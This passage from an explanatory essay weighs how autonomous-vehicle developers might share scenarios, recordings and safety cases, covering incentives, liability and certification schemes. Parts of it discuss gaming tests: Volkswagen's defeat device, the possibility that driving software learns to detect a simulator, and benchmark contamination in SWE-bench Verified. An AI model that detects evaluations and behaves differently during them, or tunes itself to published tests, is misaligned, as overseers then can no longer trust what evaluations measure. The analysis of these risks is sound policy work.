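Another possible benefit of sharing is outside scrutiny. In *Independent validation will help AVs meet higher safety standards*, Colford suggests that regulators begin by testing the 100 most common scenarios, such as merging into freeway traffic. Companies would help choose the scenarios but wouldn't have to reveal their own. (Colford works for Applied Intuition, which sells simulation software.) Such a test would screen out a car that can't merge, but it would reveal little about a mature system, which is more likely to fail in uncommon situations.

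Publishing the tests would let outsiders judge whether the pass marks are strict enough. To judge a particular car, they would also need its results, which the Dutch vehicle authority has withheld in Tesla's case.

### Where the seatbelt analogy fails

Musa and Khawaja compare their proposal with the three-point seatbelt, which the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin introduced in 1959. Volvo let other carmakers use the patent, and Musa and Khawaja credit the design with saving more than a million lives. The comparison fits in that Volvo gave away a basic safety measure and kept competing on everything else.

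But a patent is a public document, so Volvo gave up licence fees without revealing any secrets, and it knew exactly what it was giving away. A company that releases crash recordings can't be sure what its rivals will learn from them, and it can't take them back.

A shared test can also lose its value if developers tune their cars to pass it, whereas a seatbelt works just as well when every carmaker knows the design. A seatbelt protects its wearer directly, but a scenario improves safety only if an engineer runs it, finds a failure and fixes the car. Scenario libraries need constant upkeep too, as LG's abandoned simulator did.

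Opening the patent was also not enough to get most people to wear seatbelts. American regulators required shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s fewer than one in six Americans wore a belt. Use rose sharply after states began requiring it in 1984. The seatbelt's history therefore supports legal requirements at least as strongly as it supports voluntary sharing.

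### What engineers say their data reveal

In 2023, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed 12 people from 12 organisations for 50 to 90 minutes each. Half worked for carmakers or their suppliers, and the others worked for specialists in automated driving, including a university. All 12 saw benefits in sharing data, but most were unwilling to publish recordings of crashes and near misses because of what the recordings reveal.

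A collection of recordings can reveal how a company defines danger. One engineer explained that his team uses a person lying on the ground as a sign of a serious collision with a cyclist or motorcyclist, because the rider is likely to end up there. A rival that saw the collection could copy the idea.

Besides the machine-learning software, recordings can reveal the design of the sensors, and some come from prototypes that the company hasn't announced.

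The most sensitive information may be how the system fails. An engineering manager described going through every image her company's model had got wrong, working out why, and adding similar images to the training data. She repeated this until the model stopped making a particular mistake, then moved on to the next. Training data collected this way is close to a list of the model's past and present weaknesses.

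The last concern is legal responsibility. Many of the rare events involve drivers who were breaking the law, for example by using a phone. Publishing the recordings raises questions about who was to blame, and customers might stop letting the company record them.

Privacy worried the interviewees less. Most of their organisations already blur faces, and one interviewee's company was working on hardware to speed up homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. Sandhaus and colleagues therefore call privacy a surmountable barrier and suggest that it may serve as an excuse. That is plausible for faces and number plates, but anyone who knows the time and place of a crash may still be able to identify the people in it from a local news report.

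Twelve interviews can show that engineers have these concerns and explain how they arise, but not how common they are in the industry. Even if 12 randomly chosen engineers had all shared a concern, the true share could be as low as 78%, with 95% confidence. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts and suspect that these people were more open than most, so the wider industry may be even more reluctant to share. The study also reflects a Western viewpoint, and engineers may not know why executives and lawyers refuse to share.

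### Losing an advantage

The interviewees object to sharing mainly for commercial reasons. One called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution is the first to sell it. Musa and Khawaja reply that a company's advantage lies in its driving software and its own data, not in a scenario about a pedestrian crossing.

This is convincing for an ordinary crossing, which any competent team would test anyway. It is less convincing for rare situations. Many of the interviewees said that identifying a safety problem often takes more time and money than solving it. One described a department of 600 to 700 people who labelled the company's data. Koopman and colleagues compare the search for scenarios with drug research, which companies pay for because patents give them the first use of the results. They want to reward companies that find scenarios without creating a similar patent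 system. (Five AI, which was developing driverless cars, published their report, so it had an interest in such rewards.)

However, the advantage of keeping a scenario secret may not last long. In the earlier example, a rival would encounter the dangerous situation in its own driving after two years on average. Until then, the rival's passengers and other road users bear the risk.

### Free riding and the value of sharing

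A company may also use the validation methods others share and contribute none of its own. If enough companies do this, there will be few shared methods to use. Even a company that does contribute may share too little, because most of the benefit goes to others.

Here is an illustrative calculation with invented figures. A company has revenue of $1 billion a year and would lose 10% of it, or $100 million, if a rival's car failed badly. The rival has a 2% chance of such a failure each year. If the company shares a validation tool, the chance falls to 1%. Sharing is then worth:

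(0.02 − 0.01) × $100 million = $1 million a year

Suppose a bad failure would also cost the victims, the rival and everyone else $400 million. The lower risk is worth another $4 million a year to them, so the total benefit is $5 million a year. If sharing costs the company $3 million a year in support and lost advantage, it will keep the tool to itself, even though sharing would make everyone together at least $2 million a year better off. A payment of slightly more than $2 million a year would make sharing worthwhile for the company.

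The result depends on the assumptions. With five such rivals, each with a separate risk, sharing would be worth about $5 million a year to the company, and it would share without being paid. But lost revenue overstates the company's loss, because the company also saves the cost of the rides it no longer provides.

The 10% is the least certain figure. Experiments suggest that one company's failure can reduce trust in others, but nobody has measured the effect on a robotaxi company's revenue. The company might also gain some of the rival's customers. If they added 4% to its revenue, it would lose 6% overall, and sharing would be worth only $600,000 a year. If they added more than 10%, the company would profit from the rival's failure and have a financial reason not to help prevent it.

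The rival could buy the tool, and Koopman and colleagues suggest that governments help create a market for test tools and scenarios. But scenarios are hard to sell because a buyer can't judge a scenario's value without seeing it, and has little reason to pay after seeing it. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem with selling information. Exchanges such as Safety Pool partly avoid it by rewarding contributors with access, but a company can contribute trivial scenarios and take valuable ones unless someone checks the quality of contributions.

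### Legal liability

A company may fear that a shared recording will help someone sue it. A recording of a near miss in March could become evidence in a case about a crash in June, because it would show that the company knew about the danger. Courts can often order companies to hand over such records anyway, but sharing makes injured people more likely to know what to ask for.

Companies could share scenarios instead of recordings. A scenario could describe a cyclist who swerves around an open car door without revealing which company's car met the cyclist or what its software did. Aviation rules go further and protect people who report their own mistakes. A similar rule for driverless cars could protect the report but leave the original recordings available to courts, so victims would keep the evidence they can use now.

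Shared scenarios could also increase a company's liability. If a company never tests its system on a scenario in a public library, the lawyer for someone injured in that situation will ask why. Companies may dislike this, but it would give them a strong reason to use the library.

### Tuning to published tests

Developers who know the test can improve their score without making the car safer. Suppose a car fails 5% of a large class of situations, and a regulator publishes 1,000 scenarios from that class. The car fails about 50 of them. Its engineers add a special rule for each failure, and the car then passes all 1,000 but still fails nearly 5% of new situations.

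The engineers in this example may believe they are making progress, whereas Volkswagen cheated deliberately. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running. The software turned on the full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

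Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by putting portable equipment in two Volkswagens and driving them on ordinary roads, where one emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit. A secret test in the usual laboratory might have missed this, because the software detected laboratory conditions, whichever test was run. Driving software could likewise learn to detect a simulator, so regulators also need to compare its behaviour in simulation with its behaviour on the road.

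Published tests have caused problems for language models too. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI models can fix real software faults. Its 500 problems come from 12 public software projects, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The page labels the benchmark "flawed". In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called it "increasingly contaminated" and recommended another benchmark. The Chinese version, *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), compares training on the published solutions to seeing an exam and its answers beforehand.

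OpenAI also found faulty tests in the benchmark, according to the same announcement. It examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that marked correct solutions as wrong. Keeping the questions secret would have reduced contamination, but it would also have made these mistakes harder for outsiders to find.

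Musa and Khawaja propose publishing additional measures that expose tuning, such as how a car performs when the conditions change slightly. These measures would catch special rules that work only for the exact published scenario. But if they are public and fixed, developers can tune to them too.

### Attackers and shared blind spots

Someone could use a published weakness to cause a crash. In 2019 Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that it had made a Tesla on Autopilot steer towards the opposite lane by putting three small stickers on the road. Anyone with the right pattern could try to copy this. Publishing a test scenario in which a child runs out from behind a van helps an attacker much less.

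Keeping a weakness secret doesn't help if anyone can discover it by watching the cars. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Software companies commonly ask researchers to report security flaws privately and wait, often for 90 days, before publishing them. Car developers could do the same for weaknesses that are easy to exploit, as long as the deadline is firm.

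Sharing one tool creates a different risk, because everyone who uses it may miss the same hazard. Suppose ten companies test their cars with separate tools, each with a 10% chance of missing a certain hazard. On average, one company misses it. If all ten use one tool with the same 10% chance, the average is still one, but there is a 10% chance that every company misses the hazard, which could then cause crashes across the whole industry.

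A shared tool may still be the better choice if more people inspect and improve it. If that reduces its chance of missing the hazard to 3%, the average number of companies that miss it falls to 0.3. But the companies could do better by keeping their separate tools and exchanging the failures they find. They would then miss the hazard only if all ten tools missed it, which would have a one in ten billion chance if the tools were independent. Real tools often share assumptions, so the true chance would be much higher, but exchanging findings still keeps the benefit of using different approaches.

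### Open methods with secret test cases

The debate often treats sharing as all or nothing, but there are several options in between. Koopman and colleagues propose one for the United Kingdom that makes the method of judging public and keeps some of the tests secret:

1. A developer submits a scenario to the certification authority.
2. The authority decides whether to accept it, for example because it is likely to occur where the cars will drive, or because more than one developer has run it and passed.
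3. The developer chooses whether to make the scenario public.
4. An independent test house runs each car's software in simulation on every relevant scenario, public or secret.
5. The test house decides whether the car passed using a published method, which takes account of how likely each scenario is.
6. If the car fails a secret scenario, its developer receives only a general description, such as a failure involving a cyclist.

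Secret scenarios make tuning much harder. The car from the earlier example, which passes all 1,000 published scenarios but fails 5% of new ones, would fail about ten of 200 secret scenarios. It would pass all 200 by luck only about once in 28,000 attempts. But to have a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, the test house would need about 30,000 secret scenarios. It would also have to stop the driving software from sending recordings to its developer, or the scenarios wouldn't stay secret for long.

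Koopman and colleagues expect developers to submit scenarios to raise the standard that their competitors have to meet. This incentive favours scenarios that the developer's own car can pass. A company that has found a serious weakness in its car has a reason to keep it secret until it has fixed the problem. If the authority accepted only scenarios that at least two developers had passed, it would also leave out hazards that no car can handle yet.

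General feedback has a drawback too. A developer who hears only that the car failed with a cyclist may make it more careful around all cyclists, as intended, or may look in the wrong place and leave the fault in. Koopman and colleagues recognise a related danger, that a car could fail certification because of a very unlikely scenario its developer never sees. An independent reviewer who can examine disputed scenarios would reduce this problem and help find faulty tests like those in SWE-bench Verified.

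### Trusted third parties

A third party could hold crash recordings, study them and tell the companies what it learns. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest universities for this role. Several of their interviewees said they would be more open to sharing data with academics, because it would improve their company's reputation and reveal less to competitors. Sandhaus and colleagues also want universities to refuse agreements that prevent them from publishing enough data for others to repeat their work. A company that wants confidentiality may not accept that condition.

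Federated learning lets companies learn from one another's recordings without exchanging them. Each company trains a copy of a shared model on its own computers, and the companies combine the improvements. This could help cars recognise unusual objects. But the companies' sensors may differ, and engineers don't get a scenario to test or an explanation of why an earlier model failed just by having a better model. Outsiders can also recover parts of the training data from some models.

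Koopman and colleagues say one advantage of independent test houses is that they wouldn't face the same freedom-of-information requests as a government body. This protects trade secrets from competitors, but it could also prevent the public from finding out how a car performed. The authority could avoid this by requiring the test house to publish each car's overall result and the kinds of situation in which it failed.

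### Delayed release

A company could keep material private for a fixed period and then publish it. The delay would preserve most of the company's advantage and give it time to fix its cars. This approach suits an old simulator or a safety case for software no longer in use.

Delay is much worse for a newly discovered hazard. In the example with ten companies, the other nine together drive 45 million miles a year, so they would encounter the dangerous situation four or five times during a one-year delay. With a 90-day delay, they would encounter it about once. The right delay depends on how dangerous and how common the situation is, as well as on its commercial value.

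### Compulsory scenarios after incidents

A regulator could require a company to submit a scenario after every serious incident. The scenario would describe the road, the weather and everyone's movements, but not the car's sensor readings or software. Every company would have to contribute, so none could benefit from the others' scenarios while withholding its own, and rivals would learn little about the car's design. This is close to the tiered system that Sandhaus and colleagues propose, in which companies share what others need for safety and keep other design knowledge private.

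The rule must say which incidents count. A rule that covered only collisions would have missed the times Waymo's cars committed school bus violations or blocked streets, so it should also cover traffic citations, blocked emergency vehicles and cars that someone has to retrieve. Near misses are harder to include, because each company defines them differently, and a company that looks harder for them would have more to report.

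The scenario must also be general enough to be useful. Other developers would learn less from an exact copy of the Cruise crash than from a broader test in which someone is already under the car. Companies have little reason to write the broader version, so independent investigators should write or at least check it.

### What suits each kind of material

No single arrangement works for everything that a company could share. Based on the arguments above, these seem the most suitable:

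| Material | Suitable arrangement | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Publish them | Many companies may rely on the same method |
| Software and simulators | Publish general tools, and release company-specific ones after a delay | Someone has to pay for upkeep |
| Scenarios | Require them after incidents, and keep some other test cases secret | Companies may hold back situations their own cars can't handle |
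| Metrics with pass marks | Publish them | Developers can tune to them unless some test cases are secret |
| Incident and mileage data | Publish counts and miles, and give detailed recordings to a third party | Outsiders have to trust the third party's analysis |
| Complete safety cases | Give them to an independent assessor, publish a summary, and release the rest after a delay | The full version may describe software that the company has already replaced |

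The case for openness is strongest for validation algorithms, which reveal no secrets, and for pass marks, because the public can't judge a claim that a car passed unless they know what counted as passing. Companies can publish mileage nearly as easily, although it gives competitors some idea of how fast a company is growing.

Safety cases are the hardest to share, because they describe weaknesses that could help an attacker or a competitor. A summary is safer to publish, but if the developer writes it, it may leave out the most important objections. The independent assessor could write it instead, listing the main claims, the kind of evidence for each and the objections that the developer hasn't resolved. Passengers and cities could then see which risks the developer has accepted on their behalf, without seeing its code or recordings.
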